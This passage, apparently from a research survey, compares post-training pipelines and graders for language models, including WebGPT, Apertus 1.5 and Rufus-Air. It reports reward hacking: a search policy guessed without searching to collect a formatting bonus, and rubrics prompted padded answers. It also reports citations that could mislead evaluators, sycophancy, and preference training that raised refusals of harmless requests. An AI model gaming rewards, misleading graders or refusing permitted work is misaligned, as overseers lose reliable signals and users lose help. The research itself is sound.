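Σₜ D( π(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_frozen(· | x, f, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

averaged over the answers whose critiques passed the filter. Suppose the model is about to write how many astronauts walked on the Moon, and gives "three" a probability of 0.6 and "two" 0.4. After the critique "check who stayed in orbit", the frozen copy gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The loss at this token is 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.8) ≈ 0.38 nats, and reducing it makes "two" more likely. The critic never had to know the number. The method is close to SDFT, in which the teacher reads an expert's demonstration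 in place of a critique.

During training, Phi-4's average accuracy on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%, and the gain lasted to the end of training. Qwen3-4B, trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic, rose from an average accuracy of 38.2% on 121 science questions to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end. Both peaks are optimistic because the researchers selected them using the same questions they used to report the results.

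Jin and colleagues compared the trained models only with the same models before training. The filter also depends on knowing whether the revised answer is correct, and a developer who knows that could use ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The experiment therefore doesn't show that weak critiques make better use of this knowledge than reinforcement learning would, or that the method would work on essays or research plans, which have no answer key.

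### Errors that graders make

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI and found that they preferred their own output to better work by people. A developer who let such a model select demonstrations might discard the best human ones. This bias probably matters less when a grader compares two answers from the same policy, as in Constitutional AI.

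Small changes in a grader's instructions can also affect what it rewards. Ye and Benton found that rubrics written from the same expert critiques differed in how well they matched the expert, and that these differences were larger than the average effect of choosing different answers for the expert to critique. Bai and colleagues changed their policy's tone by rewriting principles to discourage accusatory responses. They also drew a principle at random for each comparison, which made the reward model more reliable than using one principle throughout. Earlier tests of generative reward models showed that the order of the answers can affect the verdict too.

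Averaging several grades reduces random variation. When Ye and Benton's expert model for stories graded the same story repeatedly, its grades had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. Averaging six independent grades would cut a standard deviation of 4.5 points to 4.5/√6 ≈ 1.8 points. Averaging wouldn't correct a mistake that the grader makes every time.

Using a second model as another checker helps only if it notices different flaws. Suppose one checker misses 30% of flaws and another misses 20%. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.2 = 6%. If the second checker misses only flaws that the first one also misses, both miss 20%, and the first checker adds nothing. In general,

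share that both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

Suppose one checker misses 30% of flaws and a second misses 20%. If the second misses half of the flaws that the first misses, 15% of all flaws escape both. Developers can measure the overlap by planting 1,000 flaws and counting how many neither checker reports. A count of about 60 would suggest that the checkers' errors are independent, and a count close to 200 would suggest that the first checker also misses nearly everything the second one misses.

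Reinforcement learning can make this worse. Answers with a flaw that both checkers miss still earn a high reward, so the policy may produce more of them. The 6% figure applies to flaws in the original answers, and the share could be much higher after training.

Kutasov and colleagues found signs that a policy and its grader shared a blind spot. When they used the reward model from Claude's training to select good examples of behaviour in ethical dilemmas, the results were even worse than when a language model simply checked whether Claude had misbehaved. They believe the reward model was about as poor a judge of these situations as Claude was. They also chose Claude Sonnet 4 to write the advice conversations because the more capable Claude Opus 4 misbehaved more often in the tests.

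### Dividing the labels and checking the grader

Bai and colleagues used human labels for helpfulness and model labels for harm. They divided the labels this way to test the method, and noted that developers could use a mix of the two for both qualities. In later data, people agreed with one another far more about harm than about helpfulness. This gives the division some support, because a written principle is easier to apply consistently when people already agree on what it means.

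Another option is to send people the cases where the grader is least confident, as Jain and colleagues did with some success for factual claims. But this requires a grader whose confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong, and a grader that can't detect a flaw may still be quite confident in its judgment.

Choosing difficult cases didn't help Ye and Benton train their grader. They tried sending the expert the answers on which the grader's scores varied most, and those where its scores differed most from the expert's. Neither choice produced a better rubric than picking answers at random. Having people review uncertain cases may therefore improve the labels for those cases without making the grader better at new cases.

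Audits need a random sample, including answers the grader scored with high confidence. If people agree with 90 of 100 verdicts, the true rate of agreement is probably between about 84% and 96%. With 900 out of 1,000, the range narrows to 88–92%. Rare faults are harder to find, since a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of missing a fault that occurs in 1% of them overall. Auditors should also judge each answer before seeing the grader's verdict, because people tend to move their labels towards a model's suggestion.

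For a grader used in training, what counts is whether it ranks answers to the same prompt as the expert would. Reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely roughly in proportion to its advantage under the grader, so a small step changes the expert's average score by about

η · E[ A_expert · A_grader ]

where η is the size of the step. Suppose the grader gives four stories advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the expert gives them 1, 1, 1 and −3. The products average (1 + 1 − 1 + 3)/4 = 1, so training should help even though the grader wrongly marks down the third story.

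Ye and Benton needed about 1,000 expert judgments to measure this kind of agreement reliably. The measure helped them choose between similar graders, but it often predicted improvement during training while the expert's scores were falling, sometimes because the policy had suddenly become incoherent or far too wordy. So they also had the expert score answers during training with the rubric method. Most of that method's expert judgments went to checking for overoptimisation and choosing between graders.

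Human grading can also reveal differences that automatic tests miss. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out that benchmarks often cover only tasks that are easy to grade. In Hong's later test, Epoch's staff graded work by hand against the standard they expect of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

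### Replacing human labels or keeping them

Cost is the most obvious reason to replace human labels, but there are others. A grader can judge the policy's latest answers throughout training, so the reward model needn't become outdated while people collect new comparisons. Bai and colleagues argue that a short list of principles is easier to inspect than tens of thousands of labels, whose combined effect nobody can summarise. AI grading also spares workers from provoking and reading some of the harmful text. Human labels are also an imperfect standard, since labellers often disagree and sometimes approve wrong answers.

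The argument for keeping human labels is that they are independent of the policy. People have blind spots too, but are less likely to share those that a model and its grader both learned from similar data. People doing routine labelling may also notice something that no principle covers. Before the sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, only OpenAI's expert testers had doubts. Bai and colleagues warned that, with less human labelling, developers could more easily release models that people had not properly tested or observed.

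People may also disagree about which principles a model should follow, and using a grader to apply one side's principles more consistently won't resolve that disagreement. Bai and colleagues chose their principles informally for research and recommended that a larger group of stakeholders redevelop them.

All of these experiments used some trusted judgments or known answers. The results support using far fewer expert judgments per trained model, but they don't show what happens with none.

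## Complete pipelines, measured stage by stage

A method that works well on its own may add little once other stages have done part of the same job. To measure each stage's contribution, developers have to test the model before and after that stage in a complete pipeline. OpenAI published such tests for WebGPT in 2021, and two detailed reports from autumn 2026 do the same for current pipelines.

### WebGPT

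*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of GPT-3 that answers questions by searching the web. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a forum on Reddit. The model reads a text version of a web page and responds with a command, such as running a search, following a link or quoting a passage. Software saves each quotation with the title and domain of its page. Once the model stops browsing, it receives the question and the saved quotations and writes an answer that cites them.

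GPT-3 couldn't use these commands without being trained on their format, so training had to begin with imitation. Contractors answered questions in a graphical version of the browser, which gave them almost the same information and actions as the model. They produced about 6,000 demonstrations, at roughly 15 minutes each (about 1,500 hours in total), and about 21,500 comparisons between the model's answers, at roughly 10 minutes each (about 3,600 hours). The researchers trained the reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons and kept the rest for evaluation.

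A comparison took so long partly because the labeller had to check references. The full procedure was to rate how trustworthy each source was, mark which claims in the answer had support, and then choose the better answer. Labellers did not have to research the facts themselves. Judging whether a quotation supports a claim is much easier than judging whether the claim is true, and two labellers can follow the same procedure. They agreed with one another 73% of the time. The model being judged supplied the references that helped labellers evaluate it, whereas a critic helps by looking for flaws in an answer it did not write.

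The researchers trained the reward model only on the labellers' final choice. They also tried having it predict some of the labellers' other annotations, but this didn't significantly improve its accuracy.

Nakano and colleagues then used the reward model in two ways, starting from the imitation model each time. The table shows how often people preferred the largest model's answers, counting a tie as half.

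| System | Compared with | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | Imitation alone | 58% |
| Imitation and best-of-64 | Imitation alone | 68% |
| Imitation and best-of-64 | The demonstrators' answers | 56% |
| Imitation and best-of-64, references removed | Reddit's highest-voted answers | 69% |

A perfect copy of the demonstrators would be preferred to them half the time, so the system's 56% suggests that the reward model took it beyond imitation. The researchers note, however, that a policy could also exceed 50% by copying people's behaviour with less noise. They found that carefully tuning the imitation model closed much of the gap they had first seen between imitation and reinforcement learning, so a weak baseline would have made reinforcement learning look more effective than it was.

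Adding reinforcement learning to best-of-64 brought little further benefit. Both methods optimise the same reward model, so neither corrects its mistakes. Reinforcement learning also reduces variety, so best-of-64 has a narrower range of answers to choose from. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from imitation and best-of-n policies, which probably made it easier for reinforcement learning to exploit. Best-of-64 also has an advantage on the web, where search results are unpredictable, because it can try many more pages and judge afterwards what it found.

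Nakano and colleagues also measured how much more data helped. Doubling the demonstrations raised the policy's score from a separate reward model by about 0.13, equivalent to people preferring the new policy about 53% of the time (1 / (1 + exp(−0.13))). Doubling the comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8%, while doubling its parameters raised it by only 0.4%.

On the same scale, the 68% preference for best-of-64 corresponds to ln(0.68/0.32) ≈ 0.75. If the trend for demonstrations continued, matching that by imitation alone would take almost six doublings, or more than 80,000 hours of contractors' time. This is a long extrapolation, but it explains why OpenAI invested in comparisons.

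References can mislead the evaluators they are meant to help, because the model earns its reward when the quotations convince the labeller, whether or not they represent the evidence fairly. If a remedy is ineffective according to nine good sources and effective according to a tenth, an answer that quotes only the tenth can still have support for every claim. The researchers saw early signs of this problem in WebGPT, which usually accepted the assumptions in a question. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish would bring success, it responded that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

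WebGPT was more truthful than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. But its citations make wrong answers look more authoritative. Nakano and colleagues suggested debate as a remedy.

### Apertus 1.5

By late 2025, some developers were releasing the data, code and intermediate models for every stage of a pipeline, as *Olmo 3* (2025) does. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) summarises the Olmo 3 recipe as SFT on 2.1 million examples, then DPO on 150,000 pairs, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

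A newer open pipeline comes from Switzerland. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, describe two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, built by the universities ETH Zürich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. The smaller model went through five stages after pretraining:

1. **SFT** on 3.7 million text conversations, along with images and speech. The text came largely from public datasets, and other models wrote many of the responses. For prompts with checkable answers, a trial model made eight attempts. If all eight failed, the researchers added a stronger model's verified reasoning to the demonstration. Otherwise they used an answer without reasoning.
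2. **SFT on long documents**, to repair damage from the first stage.
3. **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards** on 349,300 prompts, including maths, programming, precise instructions and puzzles.
4. **DPO on the policy's current answers.** The policy writes 12 answers to each of about 243,000 prompts. Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, scores how helpful they are, and the best and worst form a pair.
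5. **Training on a charter**, the project's published statement of principles. A judge model reads a response and the charter, then writes feedback. The policy learns from this feedback much as in on-policy critique distillation.

No humans compared answers in these stages. The researchers took their preference prompts from an existing dataset but discarded its labels. People wrote the charter and manually checked training examples that resembled test questions.

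The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's scores, with its optional reasoning mode switched off. The first column of scores includes both SFT stages.

| Test | SFT | + verifiable rewards | + DPO | + charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 37 development tests | 47.3 | 49.3 | 54.8 | 55.0 |
| Average of 6 held-out tests | 48.2 | 50.2 | 52.6 | 51.7 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 80.2 | 85.8 | 89.6 | 90.0 |
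| Competition maths (MATH) | 35.2 | 39.7 | 44.6 | 41.4 |
| Chat, scored by an AI judge (AlpacaEval) | 20.0 | 20.6 | 32.7 | 42.7 |
| Agreement with the charter | 33.4 | 34.3 | 56.8 | 66.7 |

Verifiable rewards mostly improved skills that a program can check, and barely affected chat. DPO raised the overall average more and also improved maths, although its judge scored only helpfulness. The charter stage did what its designers wanted but lowered the maths score by 3 points.

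The researchers used the development tests to guide their decisions and never used the held-out ones to choose between versions. For the 70-billion-parameter model, preference training raised the development average by 5.9 points but the held-out average by only 0.7. The held-out set has no tests of chat or safety, where preference training helped a great deal, so overfitting isn't the only explanation for the gap. Still, anyone who saw only the development average would expect a larger general improvement than the held-out tests support.

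Preference training also made both models much more likely to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The larger model's answers on chat tests shrank from 367 to 253 tokens during reinforcement learning, then grew to 495 during preference training, while its AlpacaEval score rose from 25.9 to 59.4. AI judges often rate long answers higher, so length may account for part of that rise.

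### How the order affects a stage's apparent gain

Scoring a model after each stage of a single training sequence doesn't fully separate the stages' effects. Xu and colleagues also ran DPO directly on the smaller SFT model, with nearly the same settings, and measured how well it followed instructions.

| Training after SFT | IFEval |
|---|---|
| None | 80.2 |
| DPO on a fixed set of other models' answers | 80.0 |
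| Verifiable rewards | 85.8 |
| DPO on the policy's own answers | 86.1 |
| Verifiable rewards, then DPO on the policy's own answers | 89.6 |

In the order the researchers used, verifiable rewards came first and gained 5.6 points, then DPO added 3.8. If DPO had come first and the final score had been the same, DPO would have gained 5.9 points and verifiable rewards 3.5. The two stages partly teach the same thing, so whichever comes first appears more useful. DPO on a fixed dataset achieved nothing here, which also shows how much fresh answers matter.

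### Rufus-Air

Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) document an eight-stage pipeline at Amazon in *Rufus-Air*. They started with GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an openly available pretrained model with 106 billion parameters. Their SFT stage used 9 million examples from 17 public datasets. Seven stages of reinforcement learning followed, each starting from the previous stage's model. The table gives one of the tests each stage targeted.

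| Stage | Source of the reward | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Known answers and puzzle checkers | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| Programming | Unit tests | LiveCodeBench | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Following instructions | Rubrics, checked by code or an AI grader | Long conversations (Multi-challenge) | 31.1 | 55.8 |
| General tool use | Final state of simulated software | MCP-Atlas | 35.0 | 42.8 |
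| Software engineering | Tests run after the task | SWE-bench Verified | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Web search | AI grader that has the correct answer | BrowseComp | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| RLHF | Learned reward model | Creative writing (Arena-Hard v2) | 38.6 | 53.0 |

Amazon commissioned no new human labels. An existing open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored the policy's answers in the last stage. Human feedback therefore enters what the researchers call RLHF only indirectly, through whatever preferences shaped that reward model.

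Chang and colleagues ordered the stages mainly by how easily a policy could game each reward. Unit tests and known answers come early and the learned reward model comes last, so less training happens after the policy is exposed to the least reliable reward. The instruction stage uses an AI grader but still runs early, because the policy already followed instructions fairly well and the researchers saw no serious reward hacking there.

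Several rewards still had to be repaired. At first, the search policy earned a small bonus for formatting its answer correctly, and it learned to collect the bonus by guessing without searching. When the rubrics for instructions included optional content, the policy wrote long, repetitive answers to cover as many items as possible. Restricting the rubrics to required content made answers shorter.

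The AI grader's scores in the search stage were noisy, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation can amplify such noise. In a paired experiment, the version without the division did better at every evaluation, scoring 55.8% to 64.8% on held-out questions, compared with 49.7% to 58.7% for the version with it.

Much of the model's performance came from imitation. Before any reinforcement learning, it scored 90.8% on the 2025 AIME maths competition and 57.8% on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. The developer's post-trained version of GLM-4.5-Air, which had been through reinforcement learning, scored 84.2% and 33.6%. But reinforcement learning had already influenced the demonstrations, because several of the public datasets contain reasoning written by models trained with it, such as DeepSeek-R1.

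The programming stage mostly made the model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. The model's success rate rose by 7.3 points with one attempt but by only 2.3 points with eight.

Some of the smaller gains may be noise. Repeated runs of the same model on AIME 2025 differed by 4.6 points, and the model from the instruction stage scores 71.1% on GPQA in one table in the report and 73.4% in another. The 2.2-point gain in software engineering is therefore too small to distinguish from noise, but the 24.7-point gain on long conversations is clearly real.

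### Training specialists separately

Each of Rufus-Air's stages changes the same parameters, so a late stage can undo what an earlier one taught. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes reducing this risk by training on all the main verifiable tasks together, so that every update reflects the whole mixture. Long software-engineering tasks have their own stage because they are slow to run, and RLHF comes afterwards.

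In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trains a separate expert model for each field, such as maths or programming, with SFT and then GRPO. A single model then learns from all the experts through on-policy distillation. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA first trains its larger model with SFT, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and RLHF. It then trains specialist teachers for video, for using tools with images and for alignment, and distils their skills into one model.

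With separate experts, developers can improve one field without immediately damaging another, and can test each expert before merging. But they have to train several large models, and merging can lose some of what the experts learned.

The choice of algorithm may matter less than the tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) used SFT, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation without any new methods, and DeepSeek attributes essentially all of the improvement to better data and training environments. Chang and colleagues reached a similar view from experience, though without a full set of controlled tests. For web search, they trained on about 2,200 of 36,614 questions. They removed those the policy could answer without searching, then kept only those it solved in one to three of eight attempts.

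### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose

The companies with the strongest models publish much less. Xu and colleagues point out that the most capable models are available only through their developers' interfaces, and that even developers who release a model's parameters usually withhold its data and training recipe.

OpenAI gave an unusually full list of its reward signals after the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025, but did not publish their weights. One signal measured whether answers followed its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised this document around five values and retired much of its detailed guidance on style (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). It reasons that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, and it is exploring training methods that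 teach models why the principles matter.

This makes grading harder, because a grader can check a formatting rule fairly directly but has to interpret a value such as care or human agency. The Spec also describes the behaviour OpenAI wants, but not the data and rewards that produce it.

Anthropic publishes the constitution it trains Claude on, and has reported experiments on particular training methods. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 names supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning as its stages, and mentions verifiable rewards and rewards from generative models. Outsiders cannot work out from these accounts what each stage added to a released model.

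The table therefore compares only the three systems with published scores for their stages.

| | WebGPT (2021) | Apertus 1.5, 8 billion (2026) | Rufus-Air (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of stages | Imitation, reward model, then best-of-n or reinforcement learning | SFT, long-document SFT, verifiable rewards, DPO, charter | SFT, six stages of mostly verifiable rewards, RLHF |
| Demonstrations | About 6,000, all by people | 3.7 million text conversations, many written by models | 9 million from public datasets, many written by models |
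| New human comparisons | About 21,500 | None | None |
| Who or what judges open-ended answers | People checking references | AI graders | An existing reward model |
| Gain over imitation | Preferred 68% of the time | Average of 37 tests from 47.3 to 55.0 | GPQA from 68.2 to 75.6, IFEval from 88.3 to 95.4 |

### Errors inherited from earlier stages

Each later stage of training depends on the model produced by the stage before it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a search agent whose queries were all malformed, so every attempt earned the same reward. This was another case of the cold-start problem, and a short round of SFT on a few hundred well-formed examples fixed it.

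A training stage can also damage skills it doesn't train. The first SFT stage for Apertus used texts of up to 16,384 tokens. Afterwards, the smaller model's score on finding information in texts of 262,144 tokens had fallen from 54.8 to 8.3, while its scores on short texts hadn't changed. A developer who tested only short texts would have started reinforcement learning without noticing the drop. NVIDIA had a similar problem with Nemotron 3.5 Super. After extra training on software projects, the model scored 33.5 on texts of a million tokens, and a further 9 billion tokens of training raised this to 81.0.

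Datasets built from other models' output retain those models' habits. Xu and colleagues found answers in a multilingual dataset that gave the name of EuroLLM, the model the dataset's creators had trained, so they had other models rewrite the answers. Responses in a safety dataset refused harmless requests and occasionally complied with dangerous ones, so the researchers replaced those responses too.

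In trials with the 8-billion-parameter model, demonstrations of reasoning added 7 to 18 points in maths when the model reasoned before answering, but lowered instruction-following scores by 12 to 14 points. About a quarter of the model's reasoning became repetitive and never finished. Xu and colleagues therefore included reasoning only for prompts that the trial model couldn't solve without it.

Useful habits can survive later stages too. Xu and colleagues ran the same text-only reinforcement learning on two SFT models, one of which had also been trained on demonstrations of reasoning about images. That model kept or extended its lead in maths and general reasoning. The two models ended up level on following instructions, for which the demonstrations contained little reasoning.

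Using one family of models throughout a pipeline is another source of error. For Apertus, Qwen models wrote some of the demonstrations, scored the answers for DPO and wrote the feedback on the charter. If those models share a blind spot, Apertus can learn a mistake from the demonstrations and then have it reinforced during DPO. For one dataset, the researchers reduced this risk by having another company's model write the conversations that Qwen judged.

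### Test questions in the training data

The data added at each stage may contain questions that developers later use as a test. Chang and colleagues searched their SFT data for phrases shared with test questions and for similar meanings, and removed 4,187 of the 9 million examples. In maths and science, most of the confirmed copies were problems from the 2024 AIME. They acknowledge that such searches can't rule out every leak.

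Copied test questions are harder to find when they have been translated. Software flagged 9,114 examples as possible copies in one multilingual dataset that Xu and colleagues considered. They checked 100 by hand and estimated that 71% of the flagged examples were test questions in another language. They also used part of LEXam, a set of law exam questions, for reinforcement learning, so they stopped treating it as an independent test.

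Training can also prepare a model for a test without copying its questions. Apertus trained on constraints taken from IFEval during both SFT and reinforcement learning, and the researchers then used IFEval to measure progress. IFBench tests different constraints, so it better measures whether the skill is general.

| Model | Gain over Apertus 1.0 on IFEval | Gain on IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5, 8 billion parameters | 18.7 points | 15.6 points |
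| Apertus 1.5, 70 billion parameters | 22.7 points | 5.0 points |

The smaller model's improvement mostly carried over to the other test, but the larger model's didn't.

Repeatedly consulting a test has a similar but milder effect. Chang and colleagues ended the programming stage at the step with the highest LiveCodeBench score. Some of that peak was probably luck, so the 7.3-point gain is slightly inflated.

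### Failures that are hard to trace

A drop in scores after a training stage may not have been caused by that stage. In early tests, the larger Apertus model got worse after charter training, especially at maths, and the researchers left that stage out of the release. They later discovered that the DPO and charter runs had used inconsistent settings for the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. With the settings corrected, charter training raised agreement with the charter by 2.4%, and most other abilities stayed the same.

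Rufus-Air's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 65.6% to 67.8% in the software-engineering stage, but the finished model scored 65.6% again. Two more stages followed, and Amazon didn't run this test between them, so Chang and colleagues can't say which one lowered the score. The drop is also small enough that it may not be a real loss.

Testing every combination of stages would be too expensive. Rufus-Air has seven stages after SFT, and including or omitting each one gives 2⁷ = 128 pipelines, even without changing the order. A cheaper option is to save a copy of the model after every stage and run all the tests on each copy. Because the developers of Olmo and Apertus release these copies, other researchers can do this too. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses the released copies to track changes in how models use the information they represent internally. It includes a version of Olmo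 3 that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which helps separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of SFT.
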